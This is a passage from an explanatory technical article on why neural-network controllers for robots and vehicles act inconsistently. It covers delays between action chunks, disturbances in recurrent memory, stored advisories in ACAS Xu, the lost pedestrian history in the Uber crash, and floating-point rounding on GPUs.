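| −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −1.00 |

The two values stay close for three steps and separate in the last two. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent a change of plan, because the reading also affects the result. If the hand is slightly higher when the camera takes its image, at a position from which 60% of demonstrators passed above, the start of −0.10 ends at +1 instead of −1. A few milliseconds of delay can shift the image enough to cause this when the random start lies near the dividing line.

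### Above or below the obstacle

Black and colleagues give an example of such a change of plan arriving late. A robot is following a chunk that guides its hand above an obstacle. Between steps 3 and 4, the computer starts generating a new chunk, which would guide the hand below it. The new chunk arrives seven steps later, after the robot has carried out actions 4 to 10 of the old one and moved its hand upwards. If the software then switches chunks, the next command is action 11 of the new chunk, which was planned for a hand that had been moving downwards since step 4.

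Suppose the old plan has the hand 8 centimetres above the obstacle's centre at step 10, and the new plan has it 8 centimetres below at step 11. With 20-millisecond steps, the hand would have to move 16 centimetres in one step, a speed of 8 metres per second. The motors can't follow such a jump smoothly, and the demonstrations contained nothing like it, so the network's next plan starts from a state it was never trained on. Each plan is good on its own, but switching from one to the other partway through causes the jump.

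An older remedy, temporal ensembling, averages all the actions planned for the same moment in successive chunks. This reduces the jump, but if one chunk goes 8 centimetres above the obstacle and the next goes 8 centimetres below it, the path halfway between them hits the obstacle. Averaging works when the chunks follow the same route with small errors, but averaging two valid plans that follow different routes may produce an invalid one.

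### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues propose real-time chunking, which needs no retraining and makes the network complete the old plan instead of starting afresh. They compare this to filling in a missing part of a picture so that it fits the rest.

When a computation starts, the software first estimates how long it will take, using the longest of the last ten delays. The robot will certainly carry out that many actions of the old chunk, so the algorithm freezes them as the beginning of the new one. The old chunk also contains later actions, which the new one may still change. The algorithm pulls the new plan towards these too, but less strongly the further ahead they lie. Beyond the end of the old chunk, the network generates actions freely. For action i, counted from 0, the strength of the pull is

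$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the first six actions have a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.88 for the seventh action, 0.19 for the sixteenth and close to 0 for the twenty-fifth, and the last 25 actions have a weight of 0. The gradual decline matters most when the delay is short, because two or three frozen actions alone constrain the new chunk only weakly, and the rest of it can still switch to another route.

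A guidance term applies the weights during refinement. At each step the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, Â = A + (1 − τ)v, and compares it with the old plan. It then calculates how to shift the half-finished chunk to reduce the weighted difference, and adds this shift to the network's direction:

$$v_{\text{guided}} = v + g(\tau)\,(A_{\text{old}} - \hat A)^{\top} \operatorname{diag}(W)\, \frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A}, \qquad g(\tau) = \min\!\left(5,\; \frac{\tau^2 + (1-\tau)^2}{\tau(1-\tau)}\right).$$

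The cap of 5 is needed because the fraction is infinite at τ = 0. Robots use few refinement steps, often five, and the researchers found that with so few steps, very strong guidance made the chunks diverge.

In the one-number example, suppose the robot is already passing above, so the old plan is +1 with full weight. The random start of −0.10, which led below without guidance, now goes through −0.08, 0.21, 0.57 and 0.77 to 1.00. The network still generates the plan, but guidance moves it across the dividing line early, while the two routes are close together. In a real chunk, guidance acts directly on the frozen and overlapping actions, and the free actions change to match them because the network has learned which movements occur together.

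### How well it works

Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 runs per data point. The demonstrations for each task came from six separately trained controllers, so the data contained different ways of doing the same task. Real-time chunking solved more tasks than the alternatives they tried, and its lead grew as they raised the delay from 0 to 4 steps. Averaging plans did badly even without delay, as one would expect if the plans took different routes.

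The researchers then ran 480 episodes on a real two-armed robot, which lit a candle, plugged in network cables, made a bed, folded laundry and put dishes in a sink. They ran each of the six tasks ten times for every combination of method and delay, which took 28 hours of robot time. They added 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds of latency, for total delays of about 6, 11 or 16 steps, and measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

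When the robot stopped to wait for each chunk, throughput fell steadily as latency rose. With real-time chunking, throughput showed no measurable loss, even with 200 milliseconds of added latency. The two averaging methods could not run with 100 or 200 milliseconds added, because the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, but its lead was statistically significant only with added latency. It still finished tasks sooner after the researchers subtracted the waiting time from the stop-and-wait runs, which suggests that the robot also made fewer mistakes.

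Ten trials are too few to compare success rates on a single task. If a method truly succeeds 70% of the time, the standard error over ten trials is about 14 percentage points. The real-world tests covered only manipulation, mostly with stationary objects and time to try again. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with a university, but all three work at Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the robot model used in the tests.

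Other groups, each promoting a competing method, report weaker results for real-time chunking. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, a robot arm picked up objects and placed them in a container, with 30 trials per task and method. On the hardest task, real-time chunking completed 75% of the steps, compared with 46% for immediate switching. When the researchers added 75 or 150 milliseconds of delay, real-time chunking performed markedly worse, while immediate switching did comparatively better. They suggest that longer delays lead to fewer switches between chunks, leaving fewer jumps to correct, and that the corrections themselves can do harm.

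The extra computation may explain part of the disagreement, because a method that compensates for delay loses some of its benefit if it makes the delay longer. Guidance has to trace each estimate back through the network at every refinement step. This added 21 milliseconds of computing time in the tests by Black and colleagues (from 76 to 97), but 55 to 64 milliseconds in the grasping experiment.

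### Training the network for the delay

Several later methods leave the computing time almost unchanged. Tang and colleagues give the network the position the robot will have when the new chunk takes effect. The software can calculate this position from the actions the robot will carry out in the meantime. If the arm is at position p and two commanded movements remain, the network receives p plus those two movements. In the obstacle example, the network would receive a hand position well above the centre, so a plan that continues above becomes much more likely.

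The researchers found that existing models make little use of the robot's position and rely mainly on the images. They therefore trained the network on the same image paired with positions from several later moments, each with the actions that followed. The image alone no longer determined the correct actions, so the network had to use the position.

With a delay of four steps, this method succeeded in 81.7% of runs on the same 12 simulated tasks, compared with 51.2% for immediate switching. On a set of slower manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 96.8% of runs without delay, 97.1% with a delay of two steps and 94.6% with three. A real arm using the method returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves, but returned none with synchronous inference, immediate switching or real-time chunking. The method predicts only the robot's own position, so the image of the ball is still old and the network must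 learn to allow for the ball's flight.

Masked training addresses a related mismatch. In ordinary training, the network learns to produce a whole chunk of actions that suits the current image. During asynchronous control, the robot never executes the first d of those actions because it is still carrying out actions planned from an older image. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* describes a training method that chooses d at random and does not penalize errors in the first d actions. As training progresses, the method also replaces some of the demonstrated actions in the network's input with the network's own predictions, because those are the inputs it will receive on the robot.

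| Success in simulation (%), by delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate switching | 82.8 | 70.2 | 63.9 | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Masking alone | 86.3 | 82.5 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 63.6 |
| Full training method | 88.8 | 87.9 | 85.9 | 81.7 | 77.9 |

The same amount of extra training without masking brought no gain, so the improvement did not come from training for longer. Adding real-time chunking to the full method raised success at the longest delay only slightly, to 79.1%. On the real arm, the trained network completed 81% of the steps in the hardest grasping task.

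Wang and colleagues smooth the join between chunks after the network has produced its plan. Their robot acts 60 times a second, and at that rate even small mismatches between chunks cause jerks. A second, small network compresses 48 actions into 12 sets of numbers and expands them again, which removes movements too abrupt to fit its training data. When a new chunk arrives, the software joins the actions the robot has just executed to the rest of the new chunk and passes the whole sequence through this network. This takes about 2 milliseconds.

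In 50 trials per task, the arm wiped a vase and drew a line on a whiteboard every time, with or without the correction. On the harder task of peeling a cucumber, it succeeded in 72% of trials with immediate switching, 74% with real-time chunking, and 80% with the compressed actions and the correction. Jerk, a measure of how abruptly the motion changes, fell from 4.1 to 1.6 with that combination but rose to 4.7 with real-time chunking. On the whiteboard task, however, real-time chunking reduced jerk from 5.0 to 3.2.

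The paper argues that the joined sequence stays close to the small network's training data because both parts normally follow the same intended movement. This is plausible for peeling or drawing a line. But in the obstacle example, the old part leads above the obstacle and the new part leads below it, so smoothing the join could produce the same invalid middle path as averaging.

### Holding to a plan or reacting to news

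All these methods make the motion more continuous, but the robot can still respond too late. If somebody moves the obstacle into the upper path, the robot should switch to the lower one. If it keeps to its old plan, it will hit the obstacle even though its motion is smooth. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FASTER* that research on asynchronous control has improved smoothness but neglected reaction time.

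Their reasoning starts from when an event happens relative to the robot's readings. If it happens just before a reading, the robot can respond after one latency, L. If it happens just after, the robot must wait for the next reading, which comes only after the execution time E of s actions. With events at random moments, the average reaction times are

$$\text{synchronous: } 1.5L + 0.5E, \qquad \text{asynchronous: } L + 0.5E.$$

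Removing the stops therefore shortens the average reaction time by only half the latency. The robot used by Black and colleagues had a latency of about 0.11 seconds and executed actions for 0.5 seconds per computation, so the formula gives an average reaction time of 0.36 seconds. Adding 0.2 seconds of latency raises this to 0.56 seconds. Throughput did not fall, but the tasks barely tested reaction time because laundry and dishes rarely move by themselves. The formula underestimates reaction time for real-time chunking, since the first actions after the switch are still drawn towards the old plan.

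Tang and colleagues report that their method reacts up to 11.8 times faster than a synchronous robot. They compare worst-case reaction times of 46 milliseconds for their method and 546 for the synchronous robot, which spends 500 of those milliseconds executing its chunk. But most of the gain comes from starting a new computation as soon as the last one ends, which other asynchronous methods can also do. Real-time chunking, for example, has a worst case of 97 milliseconds, 5.6 times faster than the synchronous robot.

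Lu and colleagues shorten the latency itself by finishing the first actions of a chunk before the rest. They observed that near-term actions, which the current situation largely determines, settle after very few refinement steps, while distant ones need more. Their method completes the first action in one step instead of ten and sends it to the robot while the network continues with the others. How much time this saves depends on how much of the computing time goes into refinement. With one model on a fast processor, the time to the first action fell only from 80 to 62 milliseconds, because interpreting the images took most of that time. With another model on a cheaper processor, it fell from 400 to 129 milliseconds.

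In 15 table-tennis trials on the fast processor, where a weak return earned half a point, the robot averaged 0.80 points per ball with hurried first actions. It scored 0.53 with a version of real-time chunking that moves the work into training, 0.20 with immediate switching and 0 when it stopped to compute. The uncertainty ranges of the two best methods overlap. Hurrying the first actions slightly reduced performance in a simulated test with chains of five tasks, where the robot completed 4.09 tasks per chain instead of 4.15.

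Lu and colleagues also compared seven methods on the 12 simulated tasks. One of them, bidirectional decoding, generates many chunks and keeps one that fits the old plan well.

| Method | Delay (steps) | Runs solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate switching | 4 | 49.2 |
| Bidirectional decoding | 4 | 55.3 |
| Real-time chunking | 4 | 61.4 |
| Real-time chunking, trained version | 4 | 72.6 |
| Masked training | 4 | 77.9 |
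| Predicted robot position (VLASH) | 4 | 81.3 |
| Early first actions (FASTER) | 1 | 86.9 |

The last row has a shorter delay because the researchers subtract the time their method saves. Refinement is the only computation in this simulation, which favours FASTER far more than a test on a robot that must interpret images first. Masked training solved 87.9% of runs in its own paper when the delay was one step, so FASTER's lead here seems to come from the shorter delay rather than better plans. Small gaps in the table also mean little, since the three papers report 45.1, 49.2 and 51.2% for immediate switching at the same delay of four steps.

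The best execution horizon depends on the task. On the fast processor, Lu and colleagues had their robot start a new plan every 4 actions when playing table tennis and every 47 when folding a towel. A missed ball can't be recovered, so seeing it sooner is worth an occasional jerk. A towel stays where it is, so frequent replanning helps less, and each new plan might abandon a fold that was going well.

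## How does the network's memory change its answer to the same input?

The unfinished part of an action chunk affects a robot's movements only until the next chunk replaces it. A recurrent network's hidden state has no such limit, so two runs can respond differently to the same reading because of an event many steps earlier. This difference is a fault unless the earlier event matters for the task.

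### When the same reading requires different actions

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks on a simulated T-shaped maze. A signal at the start shows whether the treasure lies up or down from the junction at the far end of a corridor 50 or 100 cells long. The network receives no further hint, and the junction looks the same in both cases. A controller without memory can only guess which way to go there, while a good recurrent network goes up or down according to the signal it received at the start.

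The general rule uses the belief, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given all the readings and actions so far. If the controller takes action a and then receives reading y, the belief b changes to

$$b'(s') \propto O(y \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the reading in s′. The belief contains everything in the history that helps in choosing the next action. This gives a precise meaning to irrelevant history: if two histories lead to the same belief, a controller has no good reason to act differently after them, however much they differ in other ways.

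Engineers rarely know T and O exactly, so a network has to learn its own summary of the past. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information the hidden states contained about the belief. In the 50-cell maze, complete knowledge of the position and the layout is 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

A hidden state can also store the properties of an object. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an OpenAI robot hand whose network was trained in simulations that varied the cube's properties, gravity and the time step, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.13 seconds. The network never received these values as inputs. To test whether the hidden state encoded them, the researchers trained a second network to predict from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The second network's accuracy was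 close to chance at the start of a run and rose to over 80% within ten seconds of handling. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand flips the cube slowly.

Replacing a network's memory shows how much it affects behaviour. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents to find their way through mazes of 10 by 10 cells while seeing only the 3 by 3 cells around them. They then gave an agent the hidden state of another that had already learned the best route, keeping only the parts most closely related to the route and randomising the rest. The agent skipped its usual exploration, and the typical time to settle on a route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they randomised only the route-related parts instead, the benefit disappeared. A large disturbance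 of the hidden state can therefore do less harm than a small one in a different direction.

### How a disturbance travels

Suppose two runs have slightly different hidden states but receive identical readings from then on. With the update h_k = f(y_k, h_{k−1}), a small difference δ changes at each step by

$$\delta_k \approx J_k\,\delta_{k-1}, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}(y_k, h_{k-1}).$$

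The matrix J_k, called a Jacobian, contains the local gain of every number in the new hidden state with respect to every number in the old one. After n steps, the difference in memory and the resulting difference in the next action are

$$\delta_n \approx J_n J_{n-1} \cdots J_1\,\delta_0, \qquad \Delta a_{n+1} \approx \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\,\delta_n.$$

If the memory is a single number with the update h′ = ah + by, every Jacobian equals a, so a difference in memory after n steps is aⁿ times its initial value. It falls to a tenth of that value after ln 0.1 / ln a steps. At 50 steps a second, this takes about 22 steps (0.44 seconds) for a = 0.9 and about 229 steps (4.6 seconds) for a = 0.99.

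| Steps later | Disturbance left, a = 0.9 | Disturbance left, a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 22 | 10% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 229 | almost none | 10% |

In this kind of memory, useful information fades at the same rate as errors, so making the memory longer also makes errors last longer. With a = 0.9, only 0.5% of the signal at the entrance of the 50-cell maze would be left at the junction. With a = 0.99, 61% would be left, but so would 61% of the effect of a corrupted reading at the entrance.

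Many recurrent networks avoid a fixed rate by using gates. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, each number in memory follows

$$h_k = (1 - z_k)\,h_{k-1} + z_k\,c_k,$$

where c_k is a proposed new value and the gate z_k, between 0 and 1, depends on the reading and the old memory. A gate near 0 preserves the old value and a gate near 1 overwrites it. The network can thus hold a signal for a long time and discard it when it is no longer useful. But a corrupted reading that opens the gate at the wrong moment can replace the correct value, and if the gate then closes, the wrong one stays.

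A missed deadline can also cause a disturbance. Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and the reading jumps to 1 after a long time at 0. A normal update raises h from 0 to 0.1. If the computer misses that deadline and skips the update, h stays at 0, and the difference of 0.1 then shrinks by a tenth at each step. If the reading had stayed constant instead, h would already have settled and the missed update would have changed nothing. As with held commands, a miss matters more when the situation is changing quickly.

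When the memory contains several numbers, looking at each step separately can be misleading. For example, a network might store two numbers. At odd steps, it replaces the first number with twice the second and sets the second to zero, and at even steps it does the reverse. Applying either rule twice in a row would erase any disturbance, but alternating between them doubles the disturbance at every step. Disturbances are sure to fade if every step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most a fixed number λ below 1, with distance measured the same way at every step. After n steps, the distance is then at most λⁿ times the original. Some recurrent designs come with a proof of such a bound, but most trained networks don't.

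### A corrupted image that changes a much later action

To test whether trained networks respond to irrelevant history, researchers need tasks in which they know the past doesn't matter. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built ten simple video games, each with one version in which every image shows the full situation and another in which some of it is hidden. In the first version, the expected future reward depends only on the current image, so earlier images should not affect the network's estimate of that reward.

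Wang and colleagues trained networks with seven types of memory, five times each. They then measured how sensitive the value estimate near the end of a game was to a small change in each earlier image. With every type of memory and in every game, a substantial share of this sensitivity came from the first two-thirds of the game. The researchers call this value smearing. The networks had a direct connection that bypassed the memory, so they could have ignored the past, but they did not learn to. The measure gives each image's share of the total sensitivity, so a large share for old images doesn't by itself mean that those images affect the action.

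The researchers therefore also tested whether noise changed the networks' actions. They recorded games, added noise to one image, and passed the altered recordings through the networks again. One test used a memory called the linear recurrent unit (LRU) on CartPole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. In that test, the noisy image could still change the chosen action 50 and even 100 steps later.

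A network might react badly to noise because the part that interprets images was not trained on anything like it. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the first few images of a game instead of adding noise. Each image was ordinary and only the order was wrong, but the networks' later scores for the actions still changed. This also happened with a transformer, which looks back over past readings and carries no hidden state. An advantage of a controller with a fixed window of past readings is that a bad reading leaves the window after a known number of steps, which is 32 for the drone network that receives its last 32 observations.

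The experiments prove that such long-lasting effects exist, but they don't show how common they are. The experiments also used replayed recordings, so the cart never responded to the changed action. The effects don't prevent good performance under normal conditions, since the LRU networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on the fully visible version of CartPole.

Lambrechts and colleagues found that training can reduce the amount of irrelevant information in memory. They added randomly drifting variables, unrelated to the treasure, to the maze. During training, the hidden states came to contain less information about these variables and more about the maze. But with four drifting variables, the hidden states still contained more information about them than about the maze, partly because four random paths take many more bits to describe. The two studies are consistent if training reduces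 the influence of irrelevant history without removing it.

### Memories that return to a cycle

Li and colleagues came to a more favourable view of recurrent memory. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and a newer type called Mamba on their mazes and on Procgen, a collection of arcade games with computer-generated levels. They trained some networks with reinforcement learning and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that work. Each agent played the same level several times in a row, keeping its hidden state when the game reset between attempts.

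Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state followed nearly the same closed path on every attempt. The researchers interpret this path as a limit cycle, a repeating motion to which a system returns after a small push. To test this, they ran pairs of nearly identical runs and tracked the distance δ between them, counting both the state of the game and the hidden state. They then added up the logarithms of the growth from each step to the next over K steps and divided the sum by K − 1, which gives a finite-time Lyapunov indicator. The distances in between cancel out, leaving

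$$\lambda = \frac{\log \delta_{t+K} - \log \delta_t}{K-1}.$$

A negative value means that the runs ended closer together than they began. The value is a finite-time estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, which describes the long-run behaviour of the whole loop. In the one-number example, it is about −0.105 for a = 0.9 and −0.010 for a = 0.99. Over 1,000 steps, the trained networks had mostly negative values in all three plotted combinations of network, task and training method, while networks with random weights had positive values.

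The researchers also added random changes directly to the hidden state during a cycle. In the mazes and most of the games, the hidden state soon returned to the cycle. In two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, it could wander for much longer, although it partly settled on some levels. The researchers suggest that moving enemies and fish make the images less repetitive, so the images no longer bring the hidden state back to the same path.

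Their theoretical explanation relies on the readings repeating exactly every T steps. If each step also multiplies distances by a factor λ below 1, one full repetition multiplies them by λ^T, so all hidden states in the region where this holds converge to a single cycle. The researchers checked for this shrinkage at 50 successive steps of one GRU's cycle using the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which describe what would happen if the same step were repeated forever. All of them indicated shrinkage. But the two-number example above would pass a similar test at every step even though its disturbance grows, so the paired runs are stronger evidence.

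A network that returns to a stable cycle can still produce the wrong actions. Li and colleagues started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the same recorded sequence of images. Many of the states settled into stable cycles, but most of those cycles produced actions that didn't match the recording. The researchers call these mismatched cycles ghost orbits because, in a real game, the wrong actions would change the next images and break the cycle. The same images can therefore lead to different stable memories and different actions. The network may recover from a small disturbance but move to another cycle after a large one.

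### How far both findings can be true

The two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues write that agents with memory are not robust to unusual readings, while Li and colleagues use the cycles they describe to explain why recurrent networks are robust. Their experiments differ in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten simple video games, each with full and partial views | Mazes and Procgen games, with each level repeated |
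| Types of memory | Seven, including LRU, GRU and transformer | Simple recurrent network, GRU and Mamba |
| Disturbance | Noise in one image, or early images in the wrong order | Random change to the hidden state, or a tiny difference between paired runs |
| What they measured | Action scores and the chosen action | Distance between runs and the path of the hidden state |
| Longest period | 100 steps in the noise tests | 1,000 steps for the Lyapunov indicator |
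| Main result | The chosen action can change long after the disturbance | Most disturbances shrink, with slow recovery in two games |

Comparing the time scales resolves much of the conflict. A memory with a = 0.99 has a clearly negative indicator, yet it retains 37% of a disturbance after 100 steps. If two actions have nearly equal scores at that moment, much less than 37% is enough to change the choice. The indicator also depends only on the first and last distances, so it does not reflect temporary growth between them. If a disturbance grew twentyfold over the first 100 steps but ended at a tenth of its original size after 1,000, the indicator would be −0.002.

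In the LRU, a disturbance can have long-lasting effects even though the network eventually recovers. The standard design multiplies each number in the LRU's memory at every step by a fixed factor with a magnitude below 1, so any disturbance must eventually die out if the later readings are identical. Yet a corrupted image changed one of this network's actions 100 steps later.

Whether memory recovers from a disturbance also depends on the task. An agent that repeats one level receives almost the same images on every attempt, which helps its memory return to the same path. A factory robot that repeats one movement is in a similar situation, while a car in traffic is more like *Bossfight*. Neither study used a physical machine, and Li and colleagues tested only tasks with repeated attempts. The evidence so far suggests that most small disturbances of memory will fade, but they may not fade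 before the next important decision.

### Erasing the memory

In an older test, OpenAI examined what happens when a robot hand's controller suddenly loses its memory. The hand flipped a cube up to 50 times in each of 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4, as the network adapted to the particular cube. In some trials, OpenAI reset the network's hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips without changing anything else.

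After a reset, the next flip took noticeably longer, though not as long as the very first one, and the times then fell again. A reset almost never made the hand drop the cube, because the hand was already holding it in a good position and the reset didn't change that. The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips, so they leave out the most difficult cubes.

In another test, the researchers kept the hidden state but abruptly changed the simulation's physical properties. This caused more failures than erasing the hidden state, so for this task, outdated information seems to have been worse than none. The researchers suggest that the network kept choosing movements that suited the old conditions.

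The real hand may have shown a milder version of the same problem. It seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling for a while to turn one face. The researchers suspect that the hidden state had lost information needed to flip the cube, because the cube had barely moved for several seconds. They did not measure this effect. If they are right, two runs with the cube in the same position could end differently because one had spent longer on the previous turn.

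### Memory outside the network

A controller can have memory even if its network has no hidden state, because the surrounding software may store information and use it to choose what the network computes. Early neural-network prototypes of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, work this way. The system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the original design looks up the best advisory in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. A set of 45 networks approximates these tables in about 3 megabytes.

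Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The software uses two other values, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, to choose which network to run. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) lists five possible previous advisories and nine time values, from 0 to 100 seconds, which gives 45 combinations. The chosen network then scores the five advisories, and the software picks the one with the lowest score.

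The previous advisory therefore acts as a hidden state with only five possible values. It has no Jacobian, since it can't change by a small amount. Suppose the scores for "clear of conflict" and "weak left" are nearly tied in two almost identical runs, and a tiny difference in the readings leads to different advisories. At the next step, the two runs use different networks, even if their five inputs now match exactly. The memories match again if both networks output "weak left", but the difference persists if each network repeats its run's previous advisory.

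This dependence on the past can be useful. An aircraft that has begun to turn left may be safer if it continues, and a system that didn't use its last advisory could switch back and forth between two advisories whenever their scores were close. A sudden change caused by the time value is harder to justify. If a reading taken a few milliseconds later moves the estimated time across the boundary between two intervals, the system switches to another network. The two networks approximate different tables, so they may disagree even though the physical situation is almost the same.

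Checking one network at a time can't show how these switches affect a flight. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) points out that each network treats the previous advisory and the time as constants. Researchers have used a program called Reluplex to check properties of single networks. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes one such property, that the system advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. A study of a whole encounter must also follow the aircraft's motion and the switches between networks. Even when both aircraft fly at the same altitude and the time value stays at 0, the software can switch among five networks.

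### A car that lost a pedestrian's history

Memory outside a network can also fail because the software deletes it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path.

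The car's software predicted where an object would go from its classification and its previous positions. But when the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object newly classified as a vehicle or a bicycle thus had no history from which to calculate its movement. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
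|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (unchanged) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (unchanged) | Along the left lane |

The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, so it covered about 60 metres between first detecting the pedestrian and classifying her as a bicycle. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 4 metres in that time, enough for a complete record of her positions to show that she was crossing the road. But each new classification discarded her earlier positions, even though her movement had not changed.

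Keeping the history might not have been enough. Whenever the classification stayed the same, the software used her recent positions, but it also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, so it predicted that she would move along the road rather than across it. The software could predict a pedestrian's path from her observed speed, even away from a crosswalk, but only if it continually classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did in this sequence.

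The car relied on its human operator to respond in an emergency. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the force of a crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The memory failure was therefore one of several causes.

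In describing classification and tracking, the NTSB doesn't say which parts Uber had trained from data, so the crash can't be counted as a failure of a neural network's memory. The rule for discarding an object's tracking history would have been just as harmful with a hand-written classifier that changed its output as often. After the crash, Uber changed how the system combines sensor information and predicts paths so that it takes this history into account.

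## Why do two copies of the same controller disagree?

When an aircraft depends on its flight computer, engineers often install several copies, called channels, which compute the same commands and compare them. If one channel differs from the others by more than a set tolerance for long enough, the system treats it as failed and ignores it. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) describes several such systems that NASA flew. The method relies on healthy channels nearly agreeing, but two working copies of a controller can disagree because they add numbers in a different order or read the sensors at slightly different moments. If the tolerance is too tight, the system treats healthy channels as failed.

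### How the order of a sum changes the result

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. The order of addition, which changed only the last digit in the earlier example, can therefore decide the whole result:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1, \qquad 100{,}000{,}000 + (-100{,}000{,}000 + 1) = 0.$$

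In the second sum, the computer must round −99,999,999 to the nearest available number, which is −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears.

Large numbers rarely cancel so completely inside a network, so the errors are usually much smaller. A single rounding in the 32-bit format changes a result by at most 6 parts in 100 million. Many large models use bf16, a 16-bit format that halves the memory but holds only 8 significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a result by up to 0.4%.

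Large networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a long sum among many small units and then combine the partial sums. A kernel is the program that does this for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that software libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication and choose one based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Processing several inputs together as a batch changes the shape, which can change the order in which the numbers are added. Chip generations also differ in how their fast matrix units round intermediate results, and the manufacturer doesn't document this rounding.

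Only some of these things can change between two runs on the same device:

| What affects the sums | Can it change between runs on one device? |
|---|---|
| Chip generation | No |
| Version of the driver or library | Only after an update |
| Kernel chosen by a speed test | Yes, whenever the test runs again |
| Batch size | Yes, if the GPU serves several users or robots |
| Partial sums added in order of arrival | Yes, at any step |

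The speed test in the third row runs several candidate settings and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on three types of GPU, and it selected the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the test on one GPU changed the selected settings for 1 of the 9 shapes, because some candidates were almost equally fast.

A robot with its own computer normally processes one reading at a time, so its batch size doesn't change. But its developers may have tested the network by simulating many robots together on one GPU. The two copies then have the same weights but may add numbers in different orders.

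### Measurements from language and image models

Recent measurements of these effects come mainly from models that generate text or images. None of the experiments described here used a robot or a vehicle, so they can't show how often rounding changes a controller's action.

Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six image generators on three types of GPU. When they repeated a run exactly, every image was bit-for-bit identical. When they used the same random seed but generated the image in a batch instead of alone, nearly every image changed. The size of the change depended on the model. HiDream-O1 gave identical images in two of the three number formats tested, while all 100 of Emu3.5's images changed, often in their overall structure. In one model, changing the GPU had about as large an effect as batching.

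Most of the changed images were as good as the originals, though some with digits or counters were visibly worse. Four of the six models use diffusion or a closely related method, as do many controllers that plan action chunks. Rounding could therefore make a robot pass below an obstacle instead of above it. But the image generators used 30 to 50 refinement steps, while robots often use about five, so small differences had more steps in which to grow in the image generators.

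Text models show a similar pattern. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that promises reproducible answers. All outputs matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU. None matched between two GPU generations, although the scores for candidate words differed by only about 10⁻⁷. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing, and turning on the memory's error correction solved the problem. A difference in the last digit can therefore be harmless rounding or the first sign of a hardware fault.

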